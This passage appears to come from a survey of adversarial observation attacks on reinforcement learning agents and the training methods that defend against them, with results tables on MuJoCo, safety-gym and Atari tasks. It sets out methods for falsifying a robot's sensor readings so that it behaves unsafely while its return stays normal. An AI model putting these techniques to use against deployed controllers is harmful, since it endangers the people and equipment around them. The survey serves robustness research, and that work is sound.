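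| Task | No attack | Adaptive MaxDiff | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 407 / 22 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 635 / 29 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

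These are averages over five trained agents, with 50 episodes for each. Ordinary MaxDiff often lowered the return without raising the cost much, probably because a victim that performs badly also stays away from danger. The adaptive version in the table attacks only when the victim's expected future cost is high.

The Run tasks fit the theory well, since the maximum-reward attack made all three robots unsafe while their returns rose by 2% to 11%. Two of the Circle tasks fit less well, because the same attack lowered the return by 34% for the car and 83% for the drone, which an operator would notice. With exact values and a perfect search, maximising the reward could not lower the expected discounted return, because the attacker could always report the true state. The drops therefore probably come from errors in the learned values or in the gradient search.

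On Ant-Run and Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack caused much more cost than the maximum-cost attack. This is also odd, because a perfect maximum-cost attack would cause at least as much cost as any other attack. The victims rarely incurred costs in normal operation, so their cost estimates may have contained too little information to guide the attack.

These attacks need the victim's network and value estimates, but an attack can work with less access. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the task. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, it caused a higher safety cost than every other attack with the same access. In seven of those 12, it also caused a higher cost than the attacks that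 used the victim's value estimates.

Fan and colleagues point out that total cost can understate the damage an attack does. The total is the average cost per step multiplied by the number of steps, so an attack that ends the episode early, for example by crashing the victim, can have a low total. They recommend also reporting the rate of violations per step and how often episodes end early.

### Teams of agents

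*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extended the problem to teams in which the attacker can falsify the observations of only some members. The attacker maximises the team's total cost while keeping its average return at or above the normal level.

A condition on the average return can make random attacks better than deterministic ones. Suppose the attacker wants a high cost but must keep the average return at or above 90. One attack produces a cost of 10 and a return of 80, and another produces a cost of 2 and a return of 100. Only the second satisfies the condition by itself. Tossing a coin before each episode to choose between them also satisfies it, and raises the average cost from 2 to 6. If the condition applied to every episode, the attacker would have to keep track of the return so far. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity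 for Robust CMDP* (2025) similarly adds the remaining budget to the state for agents that must satisfy a constraint under uncertain physics.

MinMax, the attack by Zhu and colleagues, does not enforce the condition during its search, and the researchers check the return afterwards. The attack chooses harmful actions for the compromised agents, assuming the other agents will respond in the way that best limits the damage. It then looks for false observations that trigger those actions, much as the actor in PA-AD does.

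The table shows results for a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, three of them compromised, and a budget of 0.06. The victims are teams trained with four different algorithms, and each cell again gives the return, then the cost:

| Victim | No attack | Random noise | Maximum cost | MinMax, cost version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 66 | 497 / 129 | 528 / 123 | 538 / 130 |
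| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 619 / 0 | 597 / 0 | 624 / 19 | 627 / 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7 | 610 / 8 | 630 / 21 | 635 / 26 |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 543 / 27 | 502 / 47 | 547 / 42 | 552 / 47 |

MinMax caused more cost than the maximum-cost attack against all four teams, and the return never fell. But the differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which are about 40 for MACPO and 10 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Against MACPO and HASAC-Lagrangian, random noise was just as harmful, but it lowered the return by 5% to 8%, so the main benefit of planning the attack was that the return stayed normal.

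Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra cost from one falsified step when m agents are compromised:

extra cost ≤ 2m²εLc · [ p + γ / (1 − γ) ]

L measures how quickly the agents' behaviour changes with their observations, c limits one agent's influence on the cost, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state. Doubling the number of compromised agents quadruples this limit, while doubling the budget only doubles it. The measured costs grew more slowly, at a close to linear rate in the number of compromised agents. Against WCMASAC, MinMax added about 6, 12 and 19 to the cost with one, two and three compromised agents. Larger budgets did not always do more damage. The optimal attack cannot get weaker as its budget grows, so the search must have missed better attacks.

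### A goal learned from preferences

Some goals are hard to write down as a reward or a cost. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, learn the attacker's reward from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. If R₁ and R₂ are the total learned rewards of the two clips, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

exp(R₁) / [ exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ]

A difference of 1 between the totals corresponds to a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the reward until these predictions match the recorded choices. Bai and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is still an MDP with the same transition probabilities as before. The attacker no longer needs the victim's own reward, which an outsider may not know.

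RAT uses the learned reward to train a policy that shows the desired behaviour, and trains an adversary to make the victim imitate that policy. The two-stage attack by Qiaoben and colleagues has a similar structure, so RAT's target policy may also be one that the adversary cannot make the victim imitate within the perturbation budget.

In 16 robot-arm tests, RAT made the victim perform a different task from the one it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. It succeeded in 73% to 99% of episodes, depending on the test. SA-RL did better in only two tests, even when it received the true reward for the new task. The comparisons came from a program that always answered correctly, so the experiments do not show how well RAT works with inconsistent human judgements.

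### Perturbations that change slowly

With a fixed budget at each step, the attacker can report that the car is a metre too far left and, at the next step, a metre too far right. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, consider this unrealistic. They compare it to a wind that blows hard from one direction and then, a moment later, from the opposite one. Their attacker has to respect two limits. If pₜ is the perturbation at time t, then

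‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. If ε is one metre, the attacker then needs ten steps to move the error from one metre left to one metre right. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect, because two permitted perturbations never differ by more than 2ε.

The true state no longer determines what the attacker may do next, so its state must include the last perturbation p. The victim's lowest possible value becomes

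V(s, p) = min over p′ of Σₐ π(a | s + p′) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, p′) ]

where p′ must be within ε of zero and within ε̄ of p. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, prove that the corresponding operator is a contraction when an adversary slowly changes the physics, such as the mass of a pendulum. The same argument works for observations. An optimal attack is therefore still deterministic and memoryless, provided that the attacker keeps track of p. This doubles the size of its input, from 11 numbers to 22 on Hopper and from 111 to 222 on Ant.

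The optimality proof for PA-AD no longer applies under the new limit. The proof assumes that two false observations are equally good for the attacker if they trigger the same action. This is true under the ordinary budget, but under the new limit one may be better than the other because they leave the attacker with different options at the next step. Liang and colleagues still use PA-AD as their attack, with an LSTM that can keep a rough record of earlier perturbations.

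The additional limit cannot make an optimal attack on a fixed victim stronger, since it only removes options, but it can help an attacker that is still learning by leaving less to search. Against one robustly trained agent, the slow-changing attack did the most damage at ε̄ = 0.02 and less at larger values. Liang and colleagues add that a steady push in one direction makes it hard for a robot to keep its balance, and the attacked agent tended to fall to one side.

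### Training against slow-changing attacks

Liang and colleagues propose a defence, GRAD, that treats the agent and the attacker as opponents in a game and builds up a collection of policies for each. In each round, it trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing attackers and a new attacker against a mixture of the existing agents. It then recalculates the mixtures so that neither side could gain by changing its own. This process is proven to eventually come close to an equilibrium in a finite game with discrete actions, but the proof doesn't cover the continuous actions in the experiments.

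On five MuJoCo tasks, GRAD's average return under slow-changing attacks was 45% higher than that of the best competing defence. In a further test, the attacker had to keep the average of its last ten perturbations from changing quickly:

| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
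| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

PA-ATLA trains an agent and a PA-AD attacker in turn, and WocaR is the method from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. GRAD did best on every task, leading by 5% on HalfCheetah and 36% on Humanoid. It trained for 10 to 20 million steps, compared with 2 to 10 million for methods like PA-ATLA, and the longer training may explain part of the difference.

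Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, combined slow-changing perturbations with safety costs. These are the average costs of ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agents:

| Task | No attack | Maximum cost | Slow-changing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 7.8 | 76 | 75 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 11 | 242 |
| Car-Circle | 0.2 | 26 | 2.7 |
| Car-Run | 0.0 | 282 | 31 |

The slow-changing attack was much worse for the victim on Ball-Run, but on both car tasks the ordinary maximum-cost attack caused about nine times as much cost. The slow-changing attack also tries to lower the return, so the two attacks have different goals. Its permitted change between steps grows throughout the episode, so this limit may eventually stop restricting the attack.

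The agents that Xu and colleagues trained to resist such attacks had average costs between 0.2 and 3.8 under the slow-changing attack. Their training estimates the worst possible cost using the ordinary per-step budget. If accurate, this estimate is at least as high as the worst cost a slow-changing attacker can cause.

### How realistic is a per-step budget?

A fixed budget per step lets the attacker choose each perturbation without regard to earlier ones and makes results easy to compare. Some alternatives are designed for training rather than realism. For example, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* limits attacks so that an agent can still learn from them, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* permits only perturbations that don't change the best action.

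The per-step budget is in some ways too strong a model of faulty sensors. Real errors often persist, and they rarely push every reading in the most harmful direction at once. Liang and colleagues argue that preparing for such unlikely errors makes agents too cautious. Zouitine and colleagues make the same argument about preparing for physics that can change completely from one step to the next.

The budget can also be too weak. If a car's GPS freezes for one second at a speed of 20 metres per second, the reading ends up 20 metres out, far beyond a budget of one metre. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses a limit that allows occasional large errors:

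√( ‖δ₀‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + … ) ≤ τ

where δₜ is the perturbation at step t. With τ = 1, an attacker could make an error of 0.1 at each of 100 steps or a single error of 1. This suits brief faults, but a sensor that stays wrong for a long time would soon exceed the total.

*Illusory Attacks* (2022) reports that attackers can hide even large changes by keeping the false observations statistically consistent with what the victim expects.

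The same ε can also allow perturbations of different sizes in different experiments. The MuJoCo limits apply to normalised readings, whereas Fan and colleagues apply their limits to raw readings, with values from 0.003 in a driving simulator to 0.2 for some of the robots. Neither choice reflects the accuracy of a particular sensor. Developers testing a real robot would need a separate limit for each sensor, based on how large its errors can be and how quickly they can change.

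## Training agents against a learned adversary

A developer can use a learned attack to train an agent as well as to test one. An agent that trains on false observations may learn to act sensibly despite them. But its problem is harder than the attacker's, because only the attacker sees the true state.

### Learning against a fixed adversary

The attacker faces an ordinary MDP when the victim's policy is fixed, but Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an agent learning against a fixed adversary ν faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The POMDP has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards as the original task, but the agent receives only an observation o drawn from ν(o | s), where s is the true state.

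Memory helps in such a problem because one observation can fit several true states. Suppose the car's GPS puts it 3 metres from the wall, with an error of up to 1 metre. That reading alone places the car between 2 and 4 metres from the wall. If the car also remembers earlier readings and steering that rule out any distance above 2.5 metres, the range narrows to between 2 and 2.5 metres.

Zhang and colleagues returned to the grid where an adversary that misreported the agent's position by one cell had repeatedly sent it into a trap. They kept that adversary fixed and gave the agent's problem to SARSOP, a program that solves small POMDPs, which produced a controller with eight memory states. Each memory state prescribes an action, and the next observation determines which memory state follows. The controller almost cancelled the effect of the attack and earned close to the maximum return.

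However, SARSOP computed this controller for a single adversary, and such a defence can fail against another. In the three-state example from the 2020 paper, the adversary shows S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3. An agent that has learned this can move when it sees S2 and stay when it sees S1. It then earns 1 at every step, so every state has a value of 100. But if the adversary switches to reporting the truth, an agent that starts in S1 sees S1, stays there forever and earns nothing.

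### No policy is best from every starting state

A developer would therefore prefer a policy that does well against its worst-case adversary. In an ordinary MDP, at least one policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that an SA-MDP may have no memoryless policy with this property.

Their proof uses the same three states, with an adversary that may show any of them at any time. Always staying is worth 100 in S2 and S3, and tossing a coin is worth 50 everywhere. A policy that is best from every state would have to be worth 100 in S2 and at least 50 in S1. To earn 100 in S2, the agent must always stay there, whatever it sees. The adversary can show the same observations in S1, so the agent stays there too and earns nothing.

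The example also shows that a good defence may have to act at random. Under the optimal adversary, no deterministic policy without memory has a value above 33.67 in S1. Such a policy either always takes the same action or lets the adversary trigger the wrong one in every state.

The 2020 paper did not settle whether an agent with memory could escape this problem. In September 2026, *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* proved that it cannot. Suppose an agent with memory guarantees itself 100 from S3 and more than 0 from S1. If it starts in S1 and the adversary tells the truth, the agent must eventually risk a move, say after n reports of S1. An adversary that starts in S3 can also report S1 n times. The agent cannot tell the two cases apart, so it may also move in S3 and lose a reward it would have earned by staying. Its value from S3 is then below 100, which contradicts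 the assumption.

Waiting longer before the move only shifts the loss from one starting state to another. An agent that stays for n steps and then tosses a coin at every step has a value of 50γⁿ from S1 and 100 − 50γⁿ from S3. These values add up to 100 for every n. With γ = 0.99 and n = 69, for example, they are about 25 and 75.

### Approximate equilibria

If the developer specifies how likely each starting state is, a best policy with memory exists. The 2026 paper proves that this policy is the agent's strategy in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by changing only its own.

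The paper also gives an algorithm for finding an approximate equilibrium. The algorithm splits each time step in two, so that the adversary picks an observation and then the agent picks an action, and adapts an existing solver for games in which only one side sees the state. The solver searches until the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the game's value is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Neither side can then gain more than that tolerance by switching strategies.

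Memory can help either the agent or the adversary. In a two-step test game, the agent's value was 0.25 when neither side had memory and 0 when both did, because the adversary could then adapt its reports to the agent's first action. In a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway, memory helped the agent. Its value was 0.857 without an adversary, about 0.759 when both sides lacked memory, and 0.817 when both had it, so memory recovered about 59% of the value lost to the adversary.

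In the standard Freeway game, a fixed sequence of moves was optimal over those 12 steps, so the agent could ignore its observations and no attack could hurt it. The researchers therefore chose the start at random from two opening positions that the adversary could make look alike.

The computation grows very quickly with the length of the game. On random games with four actions per step, the solver took 52 seconds for eight steps. For ten steps, it took 2,200 seconds and used 8.6 gigabytes of memory. MuJoCo episodes can last 1,000 steps, so defences for those tasks rely on trained neural networks and have no such guarantee.

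### Penalising sensitivity to small changes

One such defence, SA-PPO, makes the agent less sensitive to its observations and doesn't train an adversary at all. Zhang and colleagues derived it in 2020 from their bound on the value an agent can lose, which shrinks as the largest possible change in its action probabilities shrinks. SA-PPO adds a penalty to the ordinary PPO objective:

penalty = (κ / 2) · Σₛ max over o in B(s) of Σⱼ [ (μⱼ(o) − μⱼ(s)) / σⱼ ]²

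Here μⱼ(s) is the agent's average action in dimension j, such as the torque on one joint. The random noise PPO adds to that action has spread σⱼ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The outer sum runs over the states the agent visited. If a false observation can change a torque from 0.5 to 0.9 and the noise has a spread of 0.2, that joint contributes (0.4 / 0.2)² = 4.

The maximisation inside the penalty is the MaxDiff attack. Zhang and colleagues solved it either by following the gradient with added random noise, or by computing an upper bound on how far any permitted observation could move the network's output and then minimising that bound. The noisy gradient search produced the more robust agent on all three tasks tested. Under the strongest of five attacks, agents trained this way kept returns of 1,403 on Hopper, 2,468 on Walker2d and 6,074 on Humanoid, compared with 733, 914 and 884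 for ordinary agents.

The penalty also worked much better than showing the agent attacked observations during training. When Zhang and colleagues applied the critic attack to half of the training steps, the Hopper agent's natural return fell to 174. It fell to 6 when they attacked every step, so the agent had hardly learned the task.

For DQN agents, the penalty applies whenever some observation in B(s) could bring another action's value close to the best action's value. In BankHeist, an agent trained with this penalty scored 1,006 under a ten-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by at most one grey level. Under the same attack, an ordinary agent scored 56, and one that had trained on attacked frames scored 9.

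Increasing the penalty helps only up to a point. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tried increasingly large values of κ on Hopper. At κ = 1, the natural return fell to 1,436, and no value of κ made the agent as robust as agents with memory trained against a learned adversary.

### Alternating training

They called this second approach alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It starts with an untrained agent and an untrained adversary and repeats four steps:

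1. The program freezes the adversary and lets the agent act on its false observations. It stores those observations, the agent's actions and the rewards.
2. PPO updates the agent to increase its return.
3. The program freezes the agent and collects data for the adversary as in SA-RL.
4. PPO updates the adversary.

The agent and the adversary are each updated once per round, so the adversary keeps adjusting as the agent improves. The agent's value network also receives the false observations. When Zhang and colleagues trained the agent's networks on the true state instead, the agents performed worse.

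The method has two optional parts, an LSTM and the penalty from SA-PPO. The LSTM gives the agent a memory, which suits the partially observed problem, and learns from sequences of up to 100 steps. The penalty targets the network's sensitivity, while the adversary targets the policy. For agents with an LSTM, Zhang and colleagues used only the noisy gradient search, with two steps per observation, because computing bounds for an LSTM takes a lot of computation.

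These alternating updates are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The agent trains against one adversary at a time and may forget how to resist an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues report that training reliably converged in their tasks, but Venkatesh and colleagues describe alternating training as resource-intensive and sometimes unstable.

Robustness did not rise steadily during training, even in the 2021 experiments. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the Walker2d agent with memory and penalty had a return of 1,744 after 40% of its training, 739 after 60% and 3,239 at the end. The Hopper agent's return fell from 3,181 after 80% of its training to 2,244 at the end.

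### The 2021 results

Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setting and kept the one that was the median under the simpler attacks, as they had when selecting victims for SA-RL. They ran SA-RL only afterwards, so that agent might not have been the median under SA-RL.

Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest average return under any of the six attacks from the SA-RL experiment:

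| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Critic attack during training | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
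| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Training against the critic attack, which is weak, helped little. On Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained this way did worse under the strongest attack than agents trained without any attack.

The full version of ATLA was the most robust on all four tasks, but how much each part helped depended on the task. On Walker2d, adding the penalty to a learned adversary and memory gained only 20 points. On Ant, the agent with memory kept 716 without the penalty and 3,765 with it. SA-PPO, which has the penalty but neither memory nor a learned adversary, kept 2,511. Ant's long observation may give small changes more ways to alter the network's output, which would explain why reducing the network's sensitivity matters more there.

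The comparison does not include an agent with memory and the penalty but no learned adversary, so readers cannot tell from the table how much of the 3,765 on Ant comes from training against an adversary.

ATLA also needed more training on three of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary agents for 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and ATLA agents for 5 million. They trained both kinds of agent for 10 million steps on Ant. ATLA has extra settings to tune, including two learning rates for the adversary.

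### Agents adapt to the adversary they meet

Later in 2021, Sun and colleagues replaced the SA-RL adversary in this scheme with PA-AD and called the result PA-ATLA. They compared PA-ATLA with the full version of ATLA under both learned attacks:

| Task | ATLA: natural | ATLA: SA-RL | ATLA: PA-AD | PA-ATLA: natural | PA-ATLA: SA-RL | PA-ATLA: PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
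| Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 4,178 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

On every task, ATLA agents did better than PA-ATLA agents under SA-RL attacks, and PA-ATLA agents did better under PA-AD attacks, so each did better against the kind of adversary it had trained with.

The advantages were very unequal, however. PA-ATLA agents were only 2% to 14% behind under SA-RL, while ATLA agents were far behind under PA-AD. The ATLA agent on Ant scored 3,765 under SA-RL but only 220 under PA-AD. Training against PA-AD therefore protected agents from SA-RL almost as well as training against SA-RL did, but the reverse was not true. The two attacks have the same optimum in theory, so an agent that resisted one optimal adversary would resist the other. The gap on Ant suggests that the SA-RL adversaries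 used in training and testing were too weak to find the agent's worst failures.

PA-ATLA agents are also vulnerable to some attacks. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent earned a reward of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, although PA-AD had been the stronger attack on the ordinary agent. In the worst case, it therefore beats ATLA by about 300 points, a much smaller margin than under PA-AD.

Sun and colleagues report that PA-ATLA needs fewer training steps than ATLA. It also made their Atari agents more robust to strong attacks with budgets of up to three grey levels.

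### Why robust agents often earn less

In the 2021 experiments, ATLA without memory or penalty lowered the natural return by 14% to 30%. Some loss is unavoidable in the three-state example, where any policy that uses its observations well is also easy to fool. But *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (ICLR 2026) argues that in many tasks the loss comes from the training process.

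Its theory covers tasks in which no permitted perturbation changes the best action. The best ordinary policy is then also the best policy under attack, so a developer should not have to choose between them. In practice, agents that trained against the strongest adversary lost between 32% and 72% of their natural return. The researchers trained 17 agents with each of the main methods and reported median performance. These are the natural returns and the lowest returns under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD:

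| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Strongest adversary | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

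The paper's explanation is that a strong adversary creates dead ends for gradient-based training. For example, a robot may have learned to shuffle forwards slowly, which is hard to disrupt but earns little reward. It may have to run unsteadily before it can learn to run robustly. A strong adversary makes it fall whenever it runs unsteadily, so each small change towards running lowers the return, and training stops at the shuffle. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution of this kind.

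The paper's proposed method, BARPO, trains against a weaker adversary. For each observation, it finds the perturbation that most changes the agent's action probabilities (the MaxDiff attack) and trains the agent to earn a high return on the perturbed observations. It also includes the ordinary PPO objective. Its agents had higher worst-case returns than agents trained against the strongest adversary, with returns more than twice as high on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

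The ordinary objective alone does not explain this result. When the researchers added it to training against the strongest adversary, the HalfCheetah agent's natural return recovered to 4,997, but its worst return stayed at 1,086, compared with 3,181 for BARPO. A weaker training adversary can therefore produce a more robust agent, because the agent makes more progress in training.

The experiments don't establish that the loss of natural return is always avoidable. They used the usual fixed budgets, under which a perturbation may well change the best action, so the theory may not apply. The comparison also omits ATLA with memory and PA-ATLA. In the 2021 results, ATLA with memory and a penalty lost at most 14% of its natural return on any task and gained slightly on Hopper, so memory or the penalty may also help training get past the dead ends.

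### Attacks that leave something to learn from

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) also weakens the adversary, but by a different amount in each state. In its example, an agent can recover from a very misleading observation in open country, but the same error on a narrow bridge may make crossing impossible. An agent that never crosses cannot learn from what is on the other side.

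The method limits an attack by what the best possible agent could still achieve against it:

Q under the attack ≥ Q_worst + α · (Q_natural − Q_worst)

Q_natural is the best achievable value of an action without an attack, and Q_worst is its best achievable value under the most harmful attack allowed. If these are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, an agent that has adapted to the attack must still be able to achieve a value of at least 68. The attack must do no harm when α is 1, and there is no such limit when α is 0.

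These values are unknown for a large task, so the program estimates them with critics trained on a slightly older copy of the agent. In each state, it considers 40 perturbation sizes and finds the largest that meets the condition. It then draws the size at random, usually below that limit, so that the critics also train on other sizes. An ordinary gradient attack determines the perturbation's direction.

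The researchers started from a trained HalfCheetah agent and continued its training for 30 million steps under such attacks, with three repetitions per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained against perturbations of one fixed size were robust at that size but much less so at clearly smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size at random made agents robust to a wider range of sizes, but the agent with α = 0.6 had a higher return at every size tested, including zero.

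Here too, the agents adapted to the attacks they encountered, in this case to the attacks' size rather than their type. The evidence for the remedy is limited to one task. The main tests also used the same one-step gradient attack as the training, so they don't show how the agents would perform against a learned adversary.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

WocaR, from the 2022 paper *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, improves the agent without training an adversary. It uses the critic of worst-case values described earlier and a smoothness penalty. Once trained, the agent runs as fast as an ordinary one.

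In the 2026 comparison, WocaR's worst return was clearly higher than SA-PPO's on HalfCheetah and slightly higher on Walker2d, but lower on Hopper and Ant. Adding the worst-case estimate therefore did not reliably improve on the penalty alone. Compared with agents trained with the strongest adversary, WocaR kept much more of its natural return on all four tasks and had a higher worst return on every task except Walker2d.

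In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues applied a similar idea to alternating training. Their adversary gets its values from the agent's worst-case critic, so it needs no separate episodes in the environment. The method is also off-policy, so unlike ATLA it can reuse old data.

### Reasoning about the hidden state

An agent can also defend itself by working out what the true state might be. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to minimise an error that depends on beliefs about the true state. The aim is to balance ordinary return against robustness, without always preparing for the worst state consistent with an observation.

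Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng developed a more pessimistic method, used by the grid agents that keep a list of the cells where they could be. After each observation, the agent removes the states that are too far from what it observed. After each action, it replaces the remaining states with those that could follow. In the GPS example, the car uses these steps to work out that it is between 2 and 2.5 metres from the wall. The agent picks the action with the best worst case over the list, and the target for learning Q uses the same rule. Checking the whole list slows every decision, so it would be useful to apply this caution only during training.

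In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether it can. Their variant, PB-GT, collects data with the cautious rule but learns with the ordinary Q-learning target. They tested both sets of learned values with the cautious rule and with the ordinary rule, which takes the action with the highest value for the observation.

Most of the protection came from using the cautious rule at test time. With the ordinary rule, PB-GT agents were about as vulnerable as agents from standard Q-learning, even though they had trained under attack. The theory predicts this when γ is below 1, because the ordinary target moves the agent's value estimates towards the best values for the task without an attack, whatever data it learns from. The cautious target added a smaller benefit on the discrete grid and no measurable benefit on the continuous one.

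On the discrete grid, however, the cautious rule's benefit depends on what the attacker can see. Against attackers that also saw the agent's list, using the cautious rule with the PB-GT values gave an average return of −611, about the same as the −612 of ordinary agents under attack. Only agents that had also learned with the cautious target kept an advantage.

The approach also requires reliable predictions of which states can follow each action. On the continuous grid and the pole-balancing task, Venkatesh and colleagues gave the agent the simulator's true dynamics, which guarantees that the true state stays in the set of possible states. A robot's developer would have to use an approximate model, and an error in that model could remove the true state from the set.

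## Measuring robustness with learned adversaries

An agent's worst-case return is its average return under the optimal adversary. Nobody can compute it exactly outside small problems, so a tester has to bound it from above and below. The agent's average return under any adversary the tester finds is an upper bound, because the optimal adversary does at least as much damage. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every permitted adversary.

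If the strongest attack so far leaves an agent with a return of 2,500, and a proof guarantees at least 400, the worst-case return lies between the two. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound and a better proof would raise the lower bound, but a failed attack changes neither.

Papers usually report only upper limits on an agent's worst-case reward, which readers can easily mistake for the worst case. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested each agent with hundreds of adversaries and wrote that the strongest "determines the true robustness of an agent". Later that year, the PA-AD attack reduced the rewards of several of the same agents much further.

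### Upper limits that fell

The agents trained with SA-PPO, which penalises sensitivity to small observation changes, went through several generations of attacks. Sun and colleagues list their average returns over 50 episodes:

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
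| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |

On Ant, random noise and MaxDiff did not reduce the agent's return. Robust Sarsa reduced it by a fifth and SA-RL by about two fifths, which still looked good compared with an ordinary agent's −872 under SA-RL. PA-AD reduced it to less than the agent would have received by standing still. The agent and the attack budget were the same in every test, so the results differed only because of which attacks the testers knew.

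The HalfCheetah agent held up much better, keeping 69% of its return under PA-AD, whereas SA-RL had pushed an ordinary agent's return below zero. Some defences therefore still help against stronger attacks, and these attacks reveal differences between agents that had looked alike under weaker ones.

Published upper limits on an agent's worst-case return have also risen, when they should only fall. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported that an SA-PPO agent on Walker2d kept a return of 2,168 under Robust Sarsa and 2,076 under a combination of Robust Sarsa and MaxDiff. The 2021 paper gives 3,808 under Robust Sarsa and a lowest return of 2,908. Both papers use the same budget, and their natural returns agree to within a point, so the agent is apparently the same. Its robustness therefore could not have improved, and 2,076 was still the best available limit in 2021. A reader of the later paper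 alone would have overestimated the agent's worst-case return by more than 800 points.

### Robust Atari agents

Sun and colleagues ran similar tests on Atari agents trained with two earlier defences. SA-DQN applies the sensitivity penalty to agents that learn action values. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, adds a loss based on bounds on how far the network's outputs can move. Because these agents are harder to attack than ordinary ones, every attack used 30 gradient steps per observation, including PA-AD's actor, which had needed only one against ordinary agents.

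| Agent and game | Budget in grey levels | No attack | Random noise | MinBest | MinBest with momentum | MaxDiff | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1 | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,235 | 1,233 | 1,236 | 1,237 |
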